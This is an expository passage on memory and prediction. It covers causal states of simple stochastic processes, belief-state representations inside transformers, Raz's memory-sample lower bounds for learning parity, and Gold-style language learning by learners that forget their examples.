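This is an average, and an agent that tracks a single even process still needs two states, or one whole bit. It learns which state the source is in when it sees the first 0, which takes 3.3 symbols on average. From then on, it only has to track whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd.

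Knowing the state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next symbol in the even state and none in the odd state, which averages to 2/3 of a bit. A general formula in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) gives the same value. An agent with no memory faces 0.918 bits of uncertainty, because a third of the symbols are 0s. (That this equals the statistical complexity is a coincidence of the numbers.)

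An agent could instead store the last k symbols. It can then work out the state by counting the 1s since the most recent 0, unless all k symbols are 1s. For even k, the source passes through the even state k/2 times while emitting k 1s in a row, and it must emit a 1 each time, so a window of only 1s has probability 2^(−k/2), or about 3% for k = 10. Such a window gives the agent no information about the state. It is equally likely from either starting state, and the source returns to its starting state after an even number of 1s, so the odds are still 2 to 1 for the even state.

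| What the agent keeps | Possible contents | Average information held | How often the state is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 symbols | 4 | 1.8 bits | 50% |
| Last 4 symbols | 12 | 3.4 bits | 25% |
| Last 10 symbols | 232 | 7.6 bits | 3% |
| Last 20 symbols | 28,656 | 14.3 bits | 0.1% |
| Even or odd | 2 | 0.9 bits | Never, after the first 0 |

No window is long enough to remove the problem. With a window of ten symbols, the agent's average uncertainty is only about 0.008 bits above the minimum, which might not matter to someone with plenty of storage. But that window needs 232 states and still predicts slightly worse than a model with two, because most of what it stores is irrelevant to what comes next.

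Comparing the even process with the golden mean process shows that what an agent stores matters as well as how much it can store. The golden mean process emits either symbol with equal probability after a 1, and always emits a 1 after a 0. Like the even process, it has two causal states with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives both processes a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits. An agent can track the state of the golden mean process perfectly by using one bit to store the last symbol. For the even process, storing the last symbol leaves the state unknown two-thirds of the time, so the agent has to use its bit to store something that no single observation shows.

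An unsuitable kind of memory can also make a source look more complicated than it is. *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies*, which is about how layers of atoms stack in crystals, approximates the even process with a model that uses the last three symbols. The model is inexact even though its statistical complexity, 1.92 bits, is about twice that of the process.

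### A source that needs infinitely many states

Predicting a source can take much more memory than running it. Suppose a machine alternates between two stages. At each step, it finishes its current stage with probability 1/2. It emits a 0 when it finishes the second stage and a 1 otherwise. The machine has two hidden states and spends half its time in each, so one bit of memory is enough to run it.

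An observer who has just seen a 0 knows that the machine is in the first stage. The 1s that follow do not show when that stage ends. If n 1s have appeared since the last 0, the machine is in the second stage with probability n/(n + 1), and the next symbol is a 0 with probability n/(2n + 2). As n increases from 0, this second probability takes the values 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5 and so on, rising toward 1/2 without ever repeating. Each value of n is therefore a separate causal state, so there are infinitely many. The statistical complexity is still finite, at about 2.7 bits, because long runs of 1s are rare.

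No finite agent can predict this source optimally. But it can count the 1s up to some limit and treat all longer runs alike:

| Agent's states | Average uncertainty about the next symbol | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.811 bits | 0.133 bits |
| 2 | 0.689 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 3 | 0.680 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 4 | 0.678 bits | 0.0006 bits |

For this source, the second state removes more than 90% of the avoidable uncertainty, and each further state cuts what is left to about a quarter. So the fact that perfect prediction requires infinite memory can matter very little in practice. How quickly this uncertainty shrinks depends on the source. Rate-distortion theory, the general theory of such trade-offs, describes how accurate a summary of a given size can be.

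An observer's belief state is the set of probabilities it gives to a source's hidden states. For the two-stage machine, the belief states can be numbered n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but for other sources there are too many to list. The Mess3 process, a standard example, has three hidden states and emits three symbols. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points that an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

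Belief states can also become unmanageable when a world has many parts. Ten independent sources with two hidden states each have 1,024 combined states, and a belief about the whole assigns a probability to every one. An agent that knows the sources are independent can keep ten separate beliefs, each a single number. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) works out when a large model splits into parts that can each update their own beliefs from the relevant portion of the history. But it excludes networks with feedback, and an agent whose actions change what it later observes is in a feedback loop with its world.

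### Learning which machine it is

So far the agent has known how its source works and has only had to track the source's state. Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume this knowledge, since their theorems start from the exact probabilities of all sequences. An agent that has to learn how the source works needs more memory.

*Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) considers an observer who does not know whether it is watching the even process or its mirror image, in which the 0s come in pairs. Each source has two causal states, plus two temporary states that an observer passes through before it knows which causal state the source is in. When the observer does not know which source it is watching, there are infinitely many temporary states, because the odds between the sources keep changing as a run of 1s gets longer. Ten 1s in a row favour the even process by 48 to 1, twelve favour it by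 96 to 1, and every two further 1s double the odds again.

A finite agent can still learn whether the even process or its mirror image is producing the sequence. Only the even process can produce an odd number of 0s between two 1s, and only its mirror image can produce an odd number of 1s between two 0s. A machine with eleven states can wait for one of these blocks, identify the source with certainty, and track its state from then on. Until the block appears, the machine predicts less well than an agent that tracks the probability of each source. The lower bound on error in the two-coin case does not apply here, because it depends on the fact that no series of tosses ever rules out either coin.

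The floor applies again if the possible sources differ only in their probabilities. For example, if the chance of a 0 in the even state is either 40% or 60%, each visit to that state is like a toss of a coin with unknown bias.

Learning takes even more memory if the agent has no list of possible sources to choose from. *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (2009) tests two algorithms that build causal states from data. Both recover the two states of the even process if they have enough data for the length of history they consider. The natural way to build causal states is to record what followed each recent history and group histories with similar continuations. With histories of ten symbols, the learner may need separate counts for 232 of them to find a machine with two states. Once it has found the machine, it can discard the counts.

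### Belief states inside trained transformers

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, is trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Its training data contain no labels for hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, still looked for belief states inside transformers. They reasoned that a network that predicts nearly as well as possible should contain the information that optimal prediction requires.

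The researchers trained a small four-layer transformer on sequences from Mess3. It could read at most ten symbols at a time. At each position in a sequence, it stored what it had computed so far as a list of 64 numbers, called the residual stream. The researchers ran all possible inputs through the trained network and calculated the correct belief state for each. They then used linear regression to find weighted sums of the 64 numbers that came as close as possible to the three probabilities in the belief state. Plotting these sums in a triangle reproduced the fractal.

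With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several checks. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the fractal still appeared. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared only gradually during training, so the network's design alone did not produce it.

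For Mess3, belief states that are far apart also give different predictions for the next symbol, so a network that represented only those predictions would have looked much the same as one that represented belief states. A second experiment distinguished between the two. Its source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. An observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and the distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that would matter only later, as an agent must with the repeating sequence. The whole pattern appeared only when the layers were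 combined.

Shai and colleagues also mention the same result for a recurrent network, which is closer to the model of an agent state because it carries its state from one symbol to the next. A transformer computes the belief at each position from the symbols in its window, so it has the large memory of a window predictor even when the state it computes is compact. If a source behaves like the even process and the window contains only 1s, no computation on that window can determine the state.

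Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a transformer does this. Bayesian updating processes the symbols one by one, but attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, processes them in parallel. In their Mess3 networks, attention starts from the belief of someone who has seen nothing and adds a correction for each earlier symbol, as if that symbol were the only one. The corrections shrink with distance, by a factor of 0.55 per step in one of their examples, so a symbol ten steps back has only about 0.3% of the weight of the current one. The sum differs from the correct belief because what one symbol implies depends on the others, and these sums form a different fractal from the correct beliefs. The next part of the network turns the sum into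 something close to the correct belief.

These networks had trained on the source they were predicting. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them newly designed. The models therefore had to learn how each source worked from the sequence itself while tracking the source's state. Their predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. After that, a linear regression could recover the belief states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and source.

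They also tested whether the network used the information, since the original experiment had shown only that it was present. Predictions stayed about as good when the researchers made targeted changes to the part of the activations that carried the belief, but became much worse when they substituted an unrelated belief. This is good evidence that the models use these representations, although the researchers had chosen sources that the models could already predict well.

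The models' predictions were less impressive than the regression results. Qwen3.5-9B, the most closely examined model, typically predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that keeps only the last three to five symbols. The smallest model often did no better than a predictor that keeps only the last symbol. Balcells and colleagues found that a separate readout from the models' inner layers usually predicted better than the models' own output, so the models seem to hold more information about the state than they use.

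Ordinary text has no known set of hidden states to compare against, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) built a hidden variable with eight states into natural-looking text. A network trained on this text represented the belief about the variable, though with more noise than an optimal observer would have. Much of this representation could come from recognising each state by its typical words. A comparison network that had seen all eight states equally often came within about 0.08 of the first network's R², and the researchers attribute the difference to knowledge of which states follow which.

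The theory of causal states also gives little guidance on how a learner should treat a past it has not seen before. Two pasts either belong to the same causal state or they do not, and the definition does not account for a new past that only resembles a familiar one. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory therefore does not predict how a network will generalise to sequences absent from its training. The paper suggests that transformers can generalise to such sequences because they represent similar causal states in similar ways.

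## Learning a parity rule with too little memory

A learner may need far more memory to learn something than to store the result, as in the search for the two states of the even process. A better method might need less memory for that search. For parity rules, however, a theorem shows that every method needs the extra memory unless it has an exponential number of samples.

A parity rule is defined by a hidden n-bit string x, which the learner has to find. Each sample consists of a random n-bit string a and a label. The label is 1 if the number of positions where a and x both have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise.

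Suppose n is 3 and the samples are 110→1, 011→1 and 111→0. The strings 110 and 111 differ only in the third position but have different labels, so the third bit of x must be 1. The sample 011→1 means that exactly one of the last two bits of x is 1, so the second bit is 0. The sample 110→1 means that exactly one of the first two bits of x is 1, so the first bit is 1 and the hidden string x is 101.

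None of these samples reveals a bit of x on its own, so the learner has to combine them. Given only 110→1, the first bit of x is as likely to be 0 as 1. Running counts, which worked for the two coins, don't help here. If x contains at least two 1s, the label is 1 half the time whether or not a has a 1 in a given position.

### Trading samples for memory

The learner can treat the samples as simultaneous equations and solve them by elimination, as in the example. It needs n independent equations, which takes about n + 1.6 samples on average because some random strings add nothing new to the earlier ones. Each sample has n + 1 bits, so storing n of them takes n² + n bits.

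*Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) describes a more compact version that needs only about n²/4 bits. After each useful sample, the learner rearranges its k stored equations so that each of the first k unknown bits appears in only one of them. That part of the equations then has a fixed pattern and takes no storage. The learner stores only the labels and the other n − k bits of each equation. Those bits total k × (n − k), which is largest when k is n/2, at n²/4.

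The learner therefore needs the most memory when it is halfway to the answer. At that point, the strings still possible could form any of more than 2^(n²/4) sets, and a learner that retains all the information it has received needs more than n²/4 bits to distinguish them. Once it has finished, it needs only n bits to store x.

At the other extreme, a learner can try the candidates for x one by one. It stores its current guess, counts how many samples in a row have agreed with that guess, and moves to the next candidate at the first disagreement. A wrong guess agrees with each sample with probability one half, so it lasts two samples on average. The whole search takes about 2^n samples.

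Raz also points out a compromise. A learner with plenty of samples can ignore every string that has a 1 in the last quarter of its positions, which leaves a smaller problem with 3n/4 unknown bits. Once it has solved that, it can find the remaining bits. The same idea works with blocks of any size:

| Learner, for n = 100 | Memory | Samples on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stores 100 independent samples, then solves them | 10,100 bits | 102 |
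| Compact elimination | About 2,550 bits | 200 |
| Blocks of 80 positions, ignoring strings with a 1 after the block | About 1,650 bits | 170 million |
| Blocks of 35 positions, in the same way | About 370 bits | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Tries candidates one by one | About 110 bits | 10³⁰ |

At a billion samples a second, the learner that uses blocks of 35 would take about 80,000 years.

### Raz's theorem

These figures show only how well certain learners do, and a better one might exist. In 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Stefan Wager conjectured that no learner does much better, and Raz proved the conjecture except for the exact constants. Any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with n. With fewer samples, its chance of identifying x is exponentially small. Before Raz's proof, nobody had proved a non-trivial lower bound on the number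 of samples for any learning problem, even for a memory no larger than one sample.

For n = 100, one sample has 101 bits, the memory threshold of n²/25 is 400 bits, and ordinary elimination needs 10,100 bits of memory. But the theorem is asymptotic and rules out nothing at this size. With memory just below n²/25, the proof covers only streams shorter than about 2^(n/60) samples. That is three samples for n = 100, and no learner could find 100 bits from three labels anyway. The theorem is useful for much longer strings. At n = 6,000, it rules out learners with up to about 1.4 million bits of memory and nearly 2^100 samples, whereas compact elimination would need 9 million bits and about 12,000 samples.

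Raz also applies this failure to cryptography. Two people who share a secret x can encrypt a one-bit message by publicly choosing a random string a and flipping the message if the label of a is 1. An eavesdropper with less than n²/25 bits of memory cannot predict the next label noticeably better than by guessing, unless they have seen exponentially many earlier strings with their labels.

### Why the learner's beliefs sharpen too slowly

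The proof represents the learner's memory as a diagram called a branching program. The diagram has a column of points for each step, with one point for each possible content of the memory, so a memory of S bits gives 2^S points per column. Each sample takes the learner along an arrow to a point in the next column, and the last point determines its answer.

The arrows can follow any rule, so the theorem holds even for learners with unlimited computing power. They can also differ from column to column, which gives the learner a clock that uses none of its memory. A clock let Cover's four-state machine avoid the lower limit on its error, but it does not help here. Random numbers don't help either, because one could fix the most favourable ones in advance.

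The belief at each point is the probability of each candidate for x, given that the learner has reached that point. At the start, all 2^n strings are equally likely. To have a fair chance of naming x, the learner must reach a point where most of the probability is on relatively few strings.

Suppose first that each point stands for a set of parity equations, as in elimination, and call it sharp if it has n/5 independent equations. For n = 100 that means 20 equations. The chance of reaching one particular sharp point is tiny:

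1. The 20 equations imply 2^20 equations in all, because any selection of them can be added together.
2. To get closer to this point, the learner needs a sample that gives one of those 2^20 equations, either directly or when added to some combination of the equations it already has.
3. Before it becomes sharp, it has fewer than 2^20 such combinations. At most 2^40 of the 2^100 possible strings will therefore do, and the next sample is one of them with a probability of at most 2^(−60).
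4. The learner needs this luck 20 times, which has a probability of about 2^(−1,200) or less if the stream is not too long.

The learner may reach any sharp point, not just this one. But with S bits of memory there are only 2^S points per column, so its total chance of reaching a sharp point stays negligible unless S is of the order of n². Elimination is just as unlikely to reach any particular sharp point, but it succeeds because it has enough points to include a suitable one for whatever samples arrive.

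The hardest part of the proof deals with memories that do not store equations. A learner might keep a majority vote over old labels, or use a method no one has thought of. Raz shows how to split each point of such a memory into several points that behave almost exactly like sets of equations. The chance of reaching a particular sharp point is about 2^(−0.14n²), while the splitting multiplies the number of points by up to about 2^(0.09n²). The difference between the exponents allows for memories of up to 0.05n², or n²/20, bits. Setting the limit at n²/25 leaves a margin for long streams.

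### Other rules and noisy labels

In *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning*, Garg, Raz and Tal (2017) extended the parity result to a large family of rules. They write a learning problem as a table with a row for each possible sample and a column for each possible rule. Each cell holds the label that the rule gives the sample. The rule is hard to learn with a small memory if every large block of the table, whichever rows and columns it is made from, contains nearly equal numbers of both labels.

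In such a table, a random sample divides almost any spread-out belief into two nearly equal halves. Whichever half the label eliminates, the remaining belief is barely closer to a given sharp belief. If this balance is strong enough, the learner needs either memory on the order of log₂(number of rules) × log₂(number of possible samples) bits or an exponential number of samples.

Tables filled in at random almost always have this property if they are large enough and neither side is vastly longer than the other. So do tables for many low-degree polynomials. A learner with too little memory cannot even find a rule that agrees with the true labels noticeably more than half the time. Smaller classes of rules have weaker limits. If the learner knows that x contains exactly ℓ 1s, with ℓ at most n/2, it needs either on the order of n × ℓ bits of memory or a number of samples exponential in ℓ.

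Wrong labels make the problem harder. Suppose each label is correct 60% of the time. The sum of two equations is then correct only 52% of the time, and the sum of three only 50.4%. Elimination adds many equations together, so its results are soon correct barely more than half the time.

A learner with enough memory can instead store on the order of n/ε² samples and look for the string that agrees with clearly more than half of them. This takes on the order of n²/ε² bits of memory. In *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise*, Garg, Kothari and colleagues (2021) proved that any learner needs either on the order of n²/ε bits of memory or exponentially many samples. For ε = 0.1, the two memory bounds differ by a factor of ten, ignoring constants. They conjecture that the higher bound is correct and that proving it will take a new method.

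### Seeing the data again

Raz's learner sees each sample once. If it could read the samples again, the data set would serve as extra read-only memory, and the learner could use its first pass to decide what to look for in the second. Programs that learn from data commonly make several passes, and Wu notes in *Tight time-space lower bound for constant-pass learning* that this had left some hope of learning parity with little memory.

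Lyu, Tal and colleagues proved in *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) that a learner that goes through its samples any fixed number of times, in the same order each time, still needs either a memory of the order of n² or a number of samples exponential in n. The proof is harder than for one pass because what the learner stored on the first pass may make the second partly predictable.

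The general theorem also has extreme constants. For three passes, it divides n² by a number proportional to 10⁵⁴, so it gives no useful bound for data sets of any realistic size. It does establish how the requirement grows with n, but two or three passes could still reduce that requirement in practice.

Many passes do save memory. Lyu and colleagues give a q-pass learner that needs on the order of n²/log q bits of memory, so the saving grows very slowly with q. If the number of passes can grow as fast as n raised to a multiple of log n, memory proportional to n is enough. For large n, this is still far fewer passes than the 2^n samples needed to try every candidate.

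For some other tasks, extra data replaces memory more gradually. Brown, Bun and Smith (2022), in *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models*, studied problems in which each example has d bits and the best rule takes κ bits to write down. A learner that uses close to the smallest possible number of examples needs about d × κ bits of memory. Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Multi-Pass Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Problems*, extended this to learners that make several passes over the data. Their lower bound on memory falls in proportion to the number of examples times the number of passes. Ten passes over 1,000 examples lower it as much as 10,000 fresh examples would, and Li and colleagues conclude that the fresh examples are at least as useful.

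*A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures* (Garg, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gradual trade-off in detecting a hidden pattern. In one of its problems, the samples are random n-bit strings, except that a few all have 1s in the same k positions. With about n³/k⁴ samples, the learner can detect the pattern just by counting 1s, which takes on the order of log n bits of memory. If it has only about n samples and k is on the order of log n, it needs nearly n² bits, even if it can make a fixed number of passes over the samples.

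A learner can also see the same data again in random order. In *XOR-Functions and Beyond in the Random Query Model*, Garg, Sundaresan and Velusamy (2026) consider a learner that sees randomly chosen positions of a fixed string, with repeats, and must determine some property of it. The learner can check whether every bit is a 1 by remembering only whether it has seen a 0. But to check whether the two halves of the string are equal, it must hold a bit until the matching position turns up, which takes about n draws on average. They prove that for this equality check, the number of draws times the number of memory bits must be at least about n². Halving the memory therefore doubles the number of draws, whereas with parity a shortage of memory can make the number of samples exponential.

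### Choosing examples and knowing more beforehand

The parity learner can't choose the strings it sees. If it could, it would ask for the label of 1000..., then of 0100..., and so on. Each label would give it one bit of x, so n queries and about n bits of memory would be enough. Raz's result therefore doesn't apply to a learner that can choose its strings freely. Some other tasks still have a trade-off between memory and queries when the learner chooses its own queries. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) concerns tasks of this kind, in which the learner searches for a point that meets a set of constraints.

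The samples must be suitably random. If each string a contained a single 1, every label would reveal one bit of the hidden string, and the learner could write it down. The limit comes from storage alone, since the learner receives all n + 1 bits of every sample without error. The theorem applies to memory made of ordinary bits, but Lyu and colleagues report that it still holds if the learner has some quantum memory as well, as long as the number of qubits grows more slowly than n. Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026), in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, proved that quantum memory can be exponentially smaller than ordinary memory even when the data arrive in random order, though for a task that, unlike parity, has many acceptable answers.

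Finally, x is a random string, so the theorem is about typical parity rules and a learner with no reason to prefer any of them. Suppose n is 100 and the learner knows that x contains at most three 1s. Only 166,751 candidates are left, and trying them one by one takes about 24 bits of memory and 170,000 samples on average. Without that knowledge, trying candidates one by one would take about 110 bits and 10³⁰ samples.

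## Learning a language from examples that are forgotten

A learner of parity rules knows that the answer has n bits, and every sample comes with a label. In 1967 E. Mark Gold set out a task with neither aid, partly to understand how children learn to speak. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes his model. A language is a set of strings, possibly infinite, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. In the version used here, the learner receives only strings that belong to the language, one at a time, and after each one it guesses which language they come from. Gold's learner remembers every example, but later researchers worked out what is still learnable when it forgets them.

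All strings can be numbered, so a language can be treated as a set of whole numbers. *Learning Languages in the Limit from Positive Information with Finitely Many Memory Changes* (Kötzing and Seidel, 2020) gives the example of a learner that sees one even number after another. It might guess "all multiples of 4" until it sees a number that is not divisible by 4, then switch to "all multiples of 2".

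### Learning in the limit

A text for a language is an infinite list that contains every member of the language and nothing else. The members can appear in any order and can repeat. A guess is a finite description of a language, such as a program that lists its members. The learner succeeds on a text if it changes its guess only finitely many times and its last guess is correct. It learns a class of languages in the limit if it succeeds on every text for every language in the class.

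The learner does not need to know that it has finished. After it has seen a thousand multiples of 4, its guess "all multiples of 4" may be correct and final, but it cannot rule out that the next number will be 6.

Some classes of languages cannot be learned from unlabelled examples, even with a perfect memory. *Learning from Informants* (2018) gives the example of all sets that lack only finitely many whole numbers. However many examples the learner has seen, it cannot tell whether a number is missing from the language or just hasn't come up yet. With labelled examples the task is easy, because the learner can guess that only the numbers labelled as missing are missing. The learner without labels lacks input rather than memory, so a test of memory needs a class that a learner with full memory can learn.

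One such class consists of the set of all positive integers together with every finite set that contains 0. A learner with full memory can follow two rules:

- Until 0 appears, guess "all positive integers".
- Once 0 has appeared, guess the set of all examples so far.

If the language is the positive integers, 0 never appears and the learner is right from the start. If the language is a finite set, all its members, including 0, have appeared after finitely many steps, and the learner's guess is correct from then on.

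### Keeping only the current guess

An iterative learner works out its next guess from its current guess and the newest example. It keeps only the guess, which is therefore its entire agent state. Rolf Wiehagen introduced this model in 1976.

An iterative learner can store examples in the program it guesses, because many different programs list the same set. For example, adding the comment "2 and 5 have appeared" to a program that lists the positive integers doesn't change which numbers it lists. Researchers call this padding. Case and Moelius (2008) point out in *U-shaped, iterative, and iterative-with-counter learning* that the learner must eventually settle on one program, so it can store only finitely many examples this way.

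For this reason, no iterative learner can learn the class above:

1. If an iterative learner learns the positive integers, there must be some finite run of positive integers after which no further positive integer changes its guess. Otherwise one could write a text that keeps changing the guess forever, by alternating between the next missing integer and a run that causes a change.
2. Say that this run is 1, 2, 3. Compare the text 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 0, ... with the text 1, 2, 3, 7, 0, 0, 0, ...
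3. The 7 does not change the guess, so the learner has the same guess in both cases when the first 0 arrives.
4. Only 0s follow, so its guesses remain the same in both cases. But the first language is {0, 1, 2, 3} and the second is {0, 1, 2, 3, 7}, so its final guess is wrong for at least one of them.

The learner would have succeeded if 0 had come first, because it could then have added each new example to its guess. It would also have succeeded with a "fat" text, in which every member appears infinitely often. At the first 0, it could have restarted from {0} and added the other members as they reappeared, using the text as extra memory. *Variants of iterative learning* studies fat texts.

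The argument depends on the requirement that the learner settle on one description. A learner that could change its description forever, as long as the description stayed correct, could store every example in a comment within it. Jain, Kötzing and colleagues (2014), in *On the Role of Update Constraints and Text-Types in Iterative Learning*, proved that letting iterative learners alternate forever among only finitely many correct descriptions does not let them learn anything more, although it does help learners with full memory.

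Kötzing and Seidel studied a learner whose memory is separate from its guess about the language. A memory with unlimited states could encode the whole history, so they allowed only finitely many states on any text for a language that the learner learns. Such a learner can learn exactly the same classes of languages as an iterative learner. The separate memory does help if the learner must never replace one correct guess with another, because an iterative learner can store a new fact only by changing its guess.

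Case and Moelius proved that any class of languages an iterative learner can learn can also be learned by an iterative learner that never abandons a correct language for a wrong one. So even though iterative learners forget their examples, they never need to lose a correct guess and find it again, which is similar to what children do when they say "spoke", then "speaked", then "spoke" again.

Iterative learners can learn some rich classes. A pattern such as aXbX generates a language when one replaces X with every possible non-empty string, using the same string in both places. In 1991 Steffen Lange and Wiehagen found an iterative learner for the class of all pattern languages. Its guess is a pattern, and it handles each new example according to length:

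- If the example is longer than the guess, it ignores the example.
- If the example is shorter, it takes the example as its new guess.
- If the lengths are equal, it keeps the letters that agree and puts variables where they differ, using the same variable for places that differ in the same way.

From aaba and abbb, the learner infers the pattern aXbX. It can forget the longer strings because the shortest ones determine the pattern. Case, Jain and colleagues (1997) proved in *Incremental Concept Learning for Bounded Data Mining* that an iterative learner can also learn languages made by combining up to k patterns, for any fixed k.

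### Keeping a few past examples

A learner with bounded example memory keeps its current guess and up to k past examples of its choice. When its store is full, it has to discard an old example to keep a new one. It must eventually stop changing its guess, but it may keep changing the stored examples forever. Lange and Zeugmann studied this model for learning from positive examples.

A learner that can store even one example can learn some classes that an iterative learner cannot. One such class consists of the set of positive integers and every set of the form {0, 1, ..., m}. As before, an iterative learner fails because it cannot recall the largest number it has seen when 0 arrives. A learner that can store one example keeps the largest number so far. It guesses "all positive integers" until 0 appears, and afterwards "everything from 0 to the largest number".

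Each further stored example makes more classes learnable, as Case and colleagues report from earlier work. But no fixed number is enough for the class of all finite sets that contain 0, which they explain with a counting argument. Suppose the learner can store three examples and has reached the point where no further positive integer changes its guess. It then sees some selection from 20 new positive integers. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible selections. The store holds at most three numbers, chosen from the 20 new ones and the three it already held, so it has only 2,048 possible contents. Many different selections must therefore leave the learner with the same guess and the same store. If only 0s follow, it ends with the same guess for all of those selections.

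Case and colleagues also studied learners with access to a database of past examples. At each step, the learner can check whether each of k particular items has appeared. Allowing more checks per step again makes more classes learnable.

Storing examples and asking whether an example has appeared before each let a learner handle classes of languages that the other does not. In one class, the examples are numbers of several kinds, which can be pictured as colours, and the learner has to notice when the same number has appeared in both red and blue. One question per step is enough, because whenever a number arrives in one of these colours, the learner can ask whether it has already appeared in the other. A learner that can store only k examples cannot know in advance which numbers to keep. In another class, the learner has to know the largest number of a certain colour so far. It can store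 that number as one example, but no fixed number of yes-or-no questions per step is a substitute for storing it.

Questions don't help with the finite sets that contain 0 either. On the text 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 0, ... the learner's guess eventually settles. The guess and the newest example then stay the same, so the learner keeps asking the same questions. It therefore asks about only finitely many numbers, and an extra number it never asks about could have appeared before the first 0 without changing its final guess.

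Case and colleagues proved, however, that one question per step makes up for all the forgotten examples if every language in the class is infinite and a single program can decide which numbers belong to which language. The learner keeps getting new examples from an infinite language and can use each one to choose what to ask about, so it can keep checking the past without having to change its guess.

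### Order, repetition and the number of examples

A set-driven learner receives the set of all examples so far, but not their order or how often each appeared. A partly set-driven learner also receives the number of steps that have passed. After the text 5, 2, 5, 0, both receive the set {0, 2, 5}, and the partly set-driven learner also receives the number 4. Neither forgets which examples it has seen. Set-driven learners can learn everything that iterative learners can and more, according to *Learning Languages with Decidable Hypotheses* (2020). For example, iterative learners cannot learn the collection made up of the positive integers and the finite sets containing 0, but set-driven learners can, because the two rules for learning it use only the set of examples.

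Work by Gisela Schäfer-Richter in 1984 and Mark Fulk in 1990 established that computable set-driven learners are weaker than computable learners with the full record. Set-driven learning assumes that order and repetition are arbitrary and carry no useful information, as *A Study on Learnability for Rigid Lambek Grammars* describes. This assumption seems safe in Gold's model because the learner has to succeed on every text. Partly set-driven learners, which also receive the number of steps, are not weaker than learners with the full record, so the number of steps makes up the whole difference.

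The following class needs the count. Its members are sets of pairs, with one set for each program p that takes no input and prints a number if it ever stops:

- If p never stops, the set is (p, 0), (p, 1), (p, 2) and so on forever.
- If p stops and prints n, the set is (p, 0), ..., (p, n).

A learner that knows the count t can run p for t steps. If p has stopped and printed n, the learner guesses the finite set, and otherwise it guesses the infinite one. If p stops, t eventually exceeds its running time, and the guess is correct from then on.

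No computable set-driven learner can learn this class. For any such learner, one can write a program p that tests the learner on {(p, 0)}, then on {(p, 0), (p, 1)}, and so on, using a standard technique that gives a program access to its own code. The program looks for a guess that includes anything beyond the examples given. If it finds one after the examples (p, 0), ..., (p, s), it prints s and stops. There are then two possibilities:

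- The program never stops. The language is then infinite, but the learner never guesses anything beyond the examples it has seen.
- The program prints s. The language is then exactly (p, 0), ..., (p, s), but the learner's guess for this set contains something else. Once all the examples have appeared, the set stays the same, and so does the wrong guess.

*Mapping Monotonic Restrictions in Inductive Inference* (2020) uses a class that also depends on whether a program stops, and attributes the weakness of set-driven learners to a lack of "learning time". A set-driven learner has to give its final answer when the last new member of a finite language arrives, because it gets no new input after that, while a learner with the count can keep computing. The set-driven learner is at a disadvantage only because computing takes time. A learner that could tell at once whether p stops would not need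 the count, and in general set-driven learners without computational limits can learn everything that learners with the full record can.

The count also makes up for not knowing the order. Let M be any computable learner that uses the full record and always produces a guess. A partly set-driven learner can imitate it:

1. It goes through the finite sequences that one can form from the examples seen so far, in a fixed order.
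2. For each sequence, it checks whether further examples from the set would change M's guess. It tries more continuations as the count grows.
3. It adopts M's guess for the first sequence for which it has found no change.

It eventually rules out every earlier sequence after which an example from the language would make M change its guess, and settles on a sequence after which no such example would. M's guess there must be correct, because M would otherwise fail on a text that begins with that sequence. Without the count, the search would stop when the last new example arrived.

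The order of the examples doesn't affect what a computable learner with full memory can learn in the limit, but it matters for an iterative learner, which can learn a finite set if 0 comes first but may fail if 0 comes last.

Order is also irrelevant to a Bayesian learner if its observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable, as with the coin tosses. But repetitions still affect what such a learner concludes. Suppose someone draws numbers at random, with replacement, from either {1, 2} or {1, ..., 100}. Each draw of a 1 or a 2 favours the smaller set by 50 to 1, so ten such draws favour it by about 10¹⁷ to 1. In Gold's model, these draws would not be evidence against the larger set, because a text may repeat 1 and 2 a billion times before it reaches 3.

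Limited memory can make order matter for coin tosses too. If the plain counter from the two-coin problem is in its top state, heads followed by tails leaves it one state lower, while tails followed by heads returns it to the top.

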